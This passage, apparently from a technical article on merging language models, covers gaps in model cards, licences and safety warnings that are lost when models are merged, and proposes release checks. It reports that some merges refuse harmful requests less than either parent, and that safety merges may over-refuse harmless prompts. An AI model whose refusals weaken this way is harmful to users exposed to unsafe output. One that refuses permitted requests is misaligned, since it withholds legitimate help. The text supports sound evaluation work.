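A correction to a merge doesn't automatically carry over to models built from it. About two months after uploading the Youko merge, aixsatoshi changed its tokenizer settings, which often include the chat template. *Llama-3-youko-chatvector-2x8B_v0.1* combines that merge with Meta's chat model in a mixture of experts, a network that chooses between several sets of weights for each token. If its builder copied the earlier settings, that model would need the same change.

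Model cards often leave out part of this history. aixsatoshi's card has only three sentences and a formula, though these at least make the merge reproducible. The page for AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT* lists the Gemma 2 base model as its only ancestor and omits Google's chat model and FuseChat. NLPowerpuffs' *multilingual_model*, a specialist from the student course, has an empty card. Even a complete list of names may not identify the weights, because AI Singapore has published at least two versions of its Gemma model under the same name. A card should therefore also give each parent's version.

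Licences and safety statements can also change as models are merged and published. Ng and colleagues write that they release their models under the MIT licence, which has few restrictions, but the card for the Llama version lists Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. Featherless' *group_model* (2026), a hosting page for another student merge, describes Qwen3-1.7B's preference alignment instead of the merge's own behaviour, and a reader could easily take this as a claim about the merge. AI Singapore's warning can also disappear if someone merges its model and lists only the method and the parents' names.

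### Checks before release

In the controlled experiments on refusal, researchers tested merges they had built for the purpose. Hitit and colleagues merged models that others had published but measured only accuracy. These studies can't show how common weakened refusal is among the merges on Hugging Face, so builders need to test their own.

Sigrist and Waldis provide a useful example of such tests because they evaluate every merge alongside both of its parents. They merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with mathematics and code models. The merges mostly scored between their parents, but those made with TIES and DARE-TIES often scored below both. They also measured how much grammatical information the models' internal states contained. It sometimes increased in the merges even as benchmark scores fell, and the two measurements ranked the models quite differently. A good result on one kind of test is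 therefore weak evidence about another, including when benchmark scores are used to infer refusal.

Three checks follow from the failures in the controlled experiments:

- **Refusal:** Give the merge and every parent the same harmful requests, and count how many each one complies with. Comparing only with the least safe parent isn't enough, because Ma and colleagues produced a merge that was less safe than both of its parents.
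- **Over-refusal:** Give them harmless requests as well, including some that mention dangerous subjects. A merge with a safety parent may refuse more of these than the chat model does.
- **Reply language:** Record the language of every answer, including refusals. With the full chat vector, Chinese-LLaMA switched to English more often on safety prompts than on ordinary questions, so a test on ordinary questions alone would have understated the problem.

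The prompts should be in the merge's target language, with an English set for comparison. Each model needs its own chat template, or the test may measure a formatting error. The builder should also count incoherent answers separately so they aren't mistaken for safe ones. AI Singapore's instruction test fails a model that completes the task in the wrong language, and that rule is worth copying.

Using the same prompts for every model makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a merge and its chat parent receive the same 300 harmful requests. The parent refuses 20 that the merge answers, and the merge refuses 5 that the parent answers, so the merge's refusal rate is 5 points lower. If either model were equally likely to be the one refusing when they differ, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The overall refusal rates alone would be weaker evidence of a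 difference, because they don't show on which prompts the models differ.

A builder who trains the model further after merging should run the checks before and after that training. Otherwise, preference training could hide a loss of refusal behaviour in the merged model, and the loss could return if someone merges the model again. The final test should use the exact files that people will download. For rinna's Bakeneko instruct model, these include eight quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision and may not behave exactly like the original.
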